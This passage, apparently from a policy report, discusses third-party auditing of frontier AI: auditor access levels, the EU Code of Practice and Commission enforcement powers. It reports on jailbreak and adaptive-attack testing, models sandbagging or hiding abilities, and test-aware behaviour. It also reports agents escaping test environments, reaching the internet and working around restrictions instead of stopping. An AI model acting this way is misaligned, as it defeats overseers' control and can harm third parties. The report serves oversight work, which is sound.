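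Finally, people should check the claimed successes, because automated judges and other software make mistakes. When Cooper and colleagues ran the published code for the short-prompt test 16 times, it recorded 11 successes in which the model did not reproduce the target text when it generated text normally. The auditor can also mix unlabelled control outputs in with the outputs being reviewed. If the reviewers accept three of 100 control outputs as genuine, she can estimate that they would accept about 3% of false findings.

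## What access do auditors get, and what do rules require?

Auditors need enough access and time to run controls and a well-funded search, and the developer usually decides how much of each they get. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed outside testing of the most capable models as it stood in December 2025. Most evaluators had the same public access as any customer, and only a few had early or privileged access. A small but growing number of projects with government institutes had tried deeper access, such as access to the model's written reasoning or internal documents. Grey-box and white-box access remained very limited.

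Confidential contracts usually set the terms of an audit. Developers can influence when the tests take place, what they cover and what the evaluators publish. Evaluators also depend on the developer's goodwill for future access and sometimes funding, which gives them a reason to avoid embarrassing the developer.

Some evaluators get more access than customers do. SecureBio, for example, tested GPT-6.2 Astra before release with the surrounding filters switched off. Access to a "helpful-only" model, a version not trained to refuse requests, is also useful because it lets evaluators measure what the model can do without jailbreaking it first.

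Auditors are often short of time as well as access. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had one week with Claude Sonnet 4 and one week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They argue that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones or rerun those that failed. An auditor with a short deadline is therefore more likely to use stored prompts, even if her access would allow an adaptive campaign.

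A short testing period also makes a clean result weaker evidence. Suppose a team has an even chance of finding a particular jailbreak within 20 working days, and the chance of success per day is constant. In a five-day test, the team would find it only 16% of the time.

### Levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence to place in an audit's conclusions. The auditor relies heavily on what the company tells her at the lowest level, but should be able to detect deliberate deception at the highest. The costs and dates in the table are rough estimates from January 2026.

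| Level | Length | Main access | Cost | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of the model, its written reasoning and next-token scores; filters on or off; some internal information | $300,000–$600,000 | Now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Grey-box access; samples of training and testing logs; safety documents; staff interviews | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
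| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; authority to examine any system or decision | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of the above, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

An AAL-1 auditor might report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence of a particular dangerous ability. She could not rule out an ability that appears only under sophisticated elicitation, or anything the company had concealed. Brundage and colleagues count the evaluation organisation METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first audits at this level.

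At AAL-2, the auditor reruns a sample of the company's tests and uses the model's internals to look for sandbagging. She also checks that the model she tested is the one customers use, in case the company gave her a more cautious version. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for developers of frontier models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced of those developers.

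The levels describe access and effort, but neither guarantees that the auditor's methods work. The blue team in the sandbagging game had the models' weights and still misjudged most of the models, so an AAL-2 auditor also needs positive controls.

### What the EU's Code of Practice requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce their risks. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Signing is voluntary, but regulators will assume that companies that follow the Code comply with the Act. CSET calls this a strong incentive to sign. The Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not listed.

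That chapter, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, covers models with "systemic risk". Its drafters expected it to apply to about 5 to 15 companies. The table lists its main testing rules, with a judgement on whether a fixed battery alone would satisfy each.

| Part of the Code | Requirement | Is a fixed battery enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Model evaluations (Measure 3.2) | State-of-the-art methods, including open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour | No |
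| Elicitation (Appendix 3.2) | Techniques that minimise under-elicitation and sandbagging, and at least match what the relevant misusers could do | No, if misusers can adapt |
| Safeguards (Appendix 3.3) | State-of-the-art tests, including under adversarial pressure such as jailbreaks or fine-tuning attacks | Very doubtful |
| Checks between full assessments (Measure 1.2) | "Lighter-touch" tests at chosen points, such as automated ones | Yes |
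| Exemption for similar models (Appendix 2.2) | Benchmark scores no higher than those of a safe reference model, and no other sign of greater risk | For the scores only |

A list of stored jailbreaks probably doesn't meet the Code's requirement for adversarial pressure, because the Code calls for state-of-the-art techniques. Adaptive attacks have broken most of a dozen published defences that had done well against stored attacks. The elicitation rule is stricter because it ties the test to a threat model. If the likely misuser is a skilled group that can fine-tune the model, the evaluators have to fine-tune it too.

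Signatories must also have qualified independent evaluators test the model before release, unless the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model or the company searches early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and still can't appoint anyone suitable. In the second case, the company must account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

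The independent evaluators are entitled to adequate access, information, time and computing power. Access includes, "as appropriate", the model's activations, gradients, next-token scores and written reasoning, as well as the model version with the fewest safeguards. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of enough time for most evaluations, four times what the evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had. The company may not store or analyse the evaluators' prompts or the model's replies without the evaluators' express permission, which helps keep a private battery secret.

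"As appropriate" leaves much open to interpretation. Charnock and colleagues suggest black-box access for minor updates, grey-box access for significant jumps in capability, and white-box access for the largest advances or whenever the release decision depends on the results. This is their own reading of the Code, and a company that offers only black-box access to a much more capable model could dispute it.

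The exemption for similar models deserves scrutiny because it relies partly on fixed benchmarks, and a model that hides its abilities gets a low score, which helps it qualify. To limit this danger, the Code requires the benchmarks to follow its ordinary evaluation rules, which refer to the appendix on elicitation. It also requires that the company have no other reasonable grounds to believe the risk has grown. This second condition depends heavily on how hard the company looks for such grounds, because the exemption also removes the duty to bring in outsiders who might find them.

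Companies must report all this to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. Their reports must include how they elicited the model's abilities, what access outside evaluators had, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples could expose a badly designed test or a broken scoring rule, but they provide almost no evidence about rare failures.

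### The Commission's own powers

The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the office can demand information, and that a company faces a fine if it fails to respond or gives misleading answers. *Article 92* of the Act, published by the European Commission, also allows the office to test a model itself if the information is insufficient to judge whether the company complies, or if the office is investigating systemic risks, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel. The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the testing.

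*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission demand access to a company's source code, model weights and the servers that host the model, as well as the ability to inspect and modify the system's state during an interaction. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the company's own employees have. It may also require the company to switch off any logging that would record the tests, so that the company can't learn the prompts and train on them. In urgent cases involving a risk of serious damage, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it finds a prima facie infringement. The regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

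On paper, these powers go well beyond the access that almost any outside evaluator now gets. Using them requires people who can fine-tune a very large model or search its activations. In 2025, the chairs who led the drafting of the safety chapter urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff and change how it recruits technical experts.

The Commission's first major use of its enforcement powers may concern accidents during testing. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic said that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The Commission sent both companies requests for information in October. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. A spokesperson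 told Bloomberg that the Commission had only sent requests and was assessing the replies, so formal proceedings had not begun by 6 December. A company that breaks the rules can be fined up to 3% of its yearly sales.

The Act exempts research, so it is unclear whether it covers these incidents. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute that the Act reaches that far. If the exemption applies, the Act would regulate the tests a company must run before release but might not cover the harm those tests cause.

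### Standards outside the EU Code

Other official bodies rely mainly on cooperation. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has tested models before release under voluntary agreements with developers and has focused on national security since 2025 (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*). The UK's AI Security Institute, which has no regulation to enforce, assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. Under such arrangements, the parties decide whether a fixed battery is enough. A government institute with skilled staff will probably ask for more, but the developer can refuse.

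The guidance on automated evaluation from NAAIMES, the international network of AI institutes, is much more compatible with fixed sets of questions. An evaluator comparing models can follow it by using a stored test, scoring consistently and reporting the settings clearly. If she wants to know the most that a model can do, she would need to tune the prompts to meet the guidance, although the questions could stay fixed. The guidance concerns automated evaluation, so following it does not show that a safeguard can withstand an attacker.

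AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations, sets minimum working conditions for evaluators. Charnock and colleagues quote its requirement for "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". The access required therefore depends on the claim being tested. Black-box access and a fixed battery could be enough to test how often a chatbot refuses a published list of requests, but would not be enough to test whether unlearning had removed knowledge from its weights.

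### The dispute over wider access

Deeper access helps auditors find faults they would miss with prompts alone. Charnock and colleagues add that it can prevent false alarms, because an evaluator with more time and context can rerun a worrying test before reporting it. Deeper access also lets evaluators check a company's claims. OpenAI once told METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results, which METR could have judged for itself if it had been given those results.

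Developers have serious reasons to limit auditors' access. Hurel and colleagues, whose project had Google's support, consulted 39 experts and identified seven kinds of security risk, including stolen models, stolen login details and access that continues after the audit ends. Even output probabilities can reveal details of a model's architecture. A dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack, and a leaked record of successful jailbreaks would help other attackers. Evaluators who work for several companies may also unintentionally carry one company's methods to another. Privacy law and export controls can also restrict what a developer may share and with whom.

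Longer audits take up staff time and can delay a release. The model may also change so much during a 20-day test that the results no longer describe the version customers get. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, argues that outside assessments can complement internal ones but can't replace them, because a company's own teams know its systems in depth. This is a good reason to give outside evaluators documents and staff time, but it only weakly supports excluding them.

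Much of the conflict is over who holds the weights, but auditors can run many useful tests without holding them. An auditor can send training data to the developer's servers and test the resulting model through an interface, much as researchers used ordinary paid fine-tuning services to make chatbots recite novels. The developer can provide activations through the same interface. The interface must not be too restrictive, however. Without the one fine-tuning setting that worked on the TAR models, for example, an audit of them would have produced a misleading clean result.

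For more sensitive material, auditors can work at the company's offices on monitored computers, with accounts that expire. Companies considering a merger already use "clean teams", small groups who are allowed to see confidential information but take no part in decisions where it would create a conflict of interest. Such measures protect the company's secrets, but they can make it easier for the company to see the auditors' prompts.

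Secure enclaves, which are sealed-off areas of a computer chip, can protect both developers and auditors. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried them with software from the non-profit OpenMined, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. Charnock and colleagues note that enclaves require all parties to be online at the same time. Until enclaves can handle the largest models, auditors will have to rely mostly on contracts and supervised access.

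Brundage and colleagues want auditors to follow financial auditors in drawing an adverse conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason. Such a rule would penalize secrecy. At present, an auditor who sees less is likely to find fewer problems, so a company can benefit from showing her less.

Independent researchers without a contract also face legal risks. Someone who tries to break a chatbot's safeguards may violate its terms of use, and the developer could close their account or threaten to sue. A legal safe harbour is a promise or a law that protects such work when the researcher follows certain rules. Brundage and colleagues recommend safe harbours for good-faith research and auditing if auditors follow established practices, so that careless auditors can still be penalized.

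The EU Code's safety chapter requires signatories to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to a model after its release, unless the exemption for similar models applies. This access must cover the most capable version of the model and the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories may not retaliate legally or technically against these evaluators for testing the model or publishing their findings. In return, the evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days.

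This promise binds only the companies that sign it, and it covers the evaluators they select under published criteria. It doesn't protect researchers whom a company turns down or those whose tests affect someone else's website.

### When a test reaches the real world

An agent with tools and an internet connection can do far more damage during a test than a chatbot that answers a list of questions. In October 2026 Anthropic reported, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them during evaluations. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

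The danger comes mainly from the tools, so even a stored task can cause harm if an agent carries it out on the live web, where the owners of affected websites never agreed to take part. Open-ended tests are more dangerous because nobody can review every step in advance, they tend to run longer, and the evaluators may have removed the model's refusals to find out what it can do.

Disconnecting the agent from the internet makes the test safer but less realistic. The Code tells signatories to test a model with the same tools it will have in use, and many customers' agents browse the live web. Evaluators can build copies of websites instead, but these may help a model recognise the test and behave better than it would elsewhere. Isolation can also fail. In the summer of 2026, agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of their test environments. Before a risky test, an auditor can ask security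 staff to try to escape from the environment themselves, and can have someone watch the agent's network traffic and stop the run if necessary.
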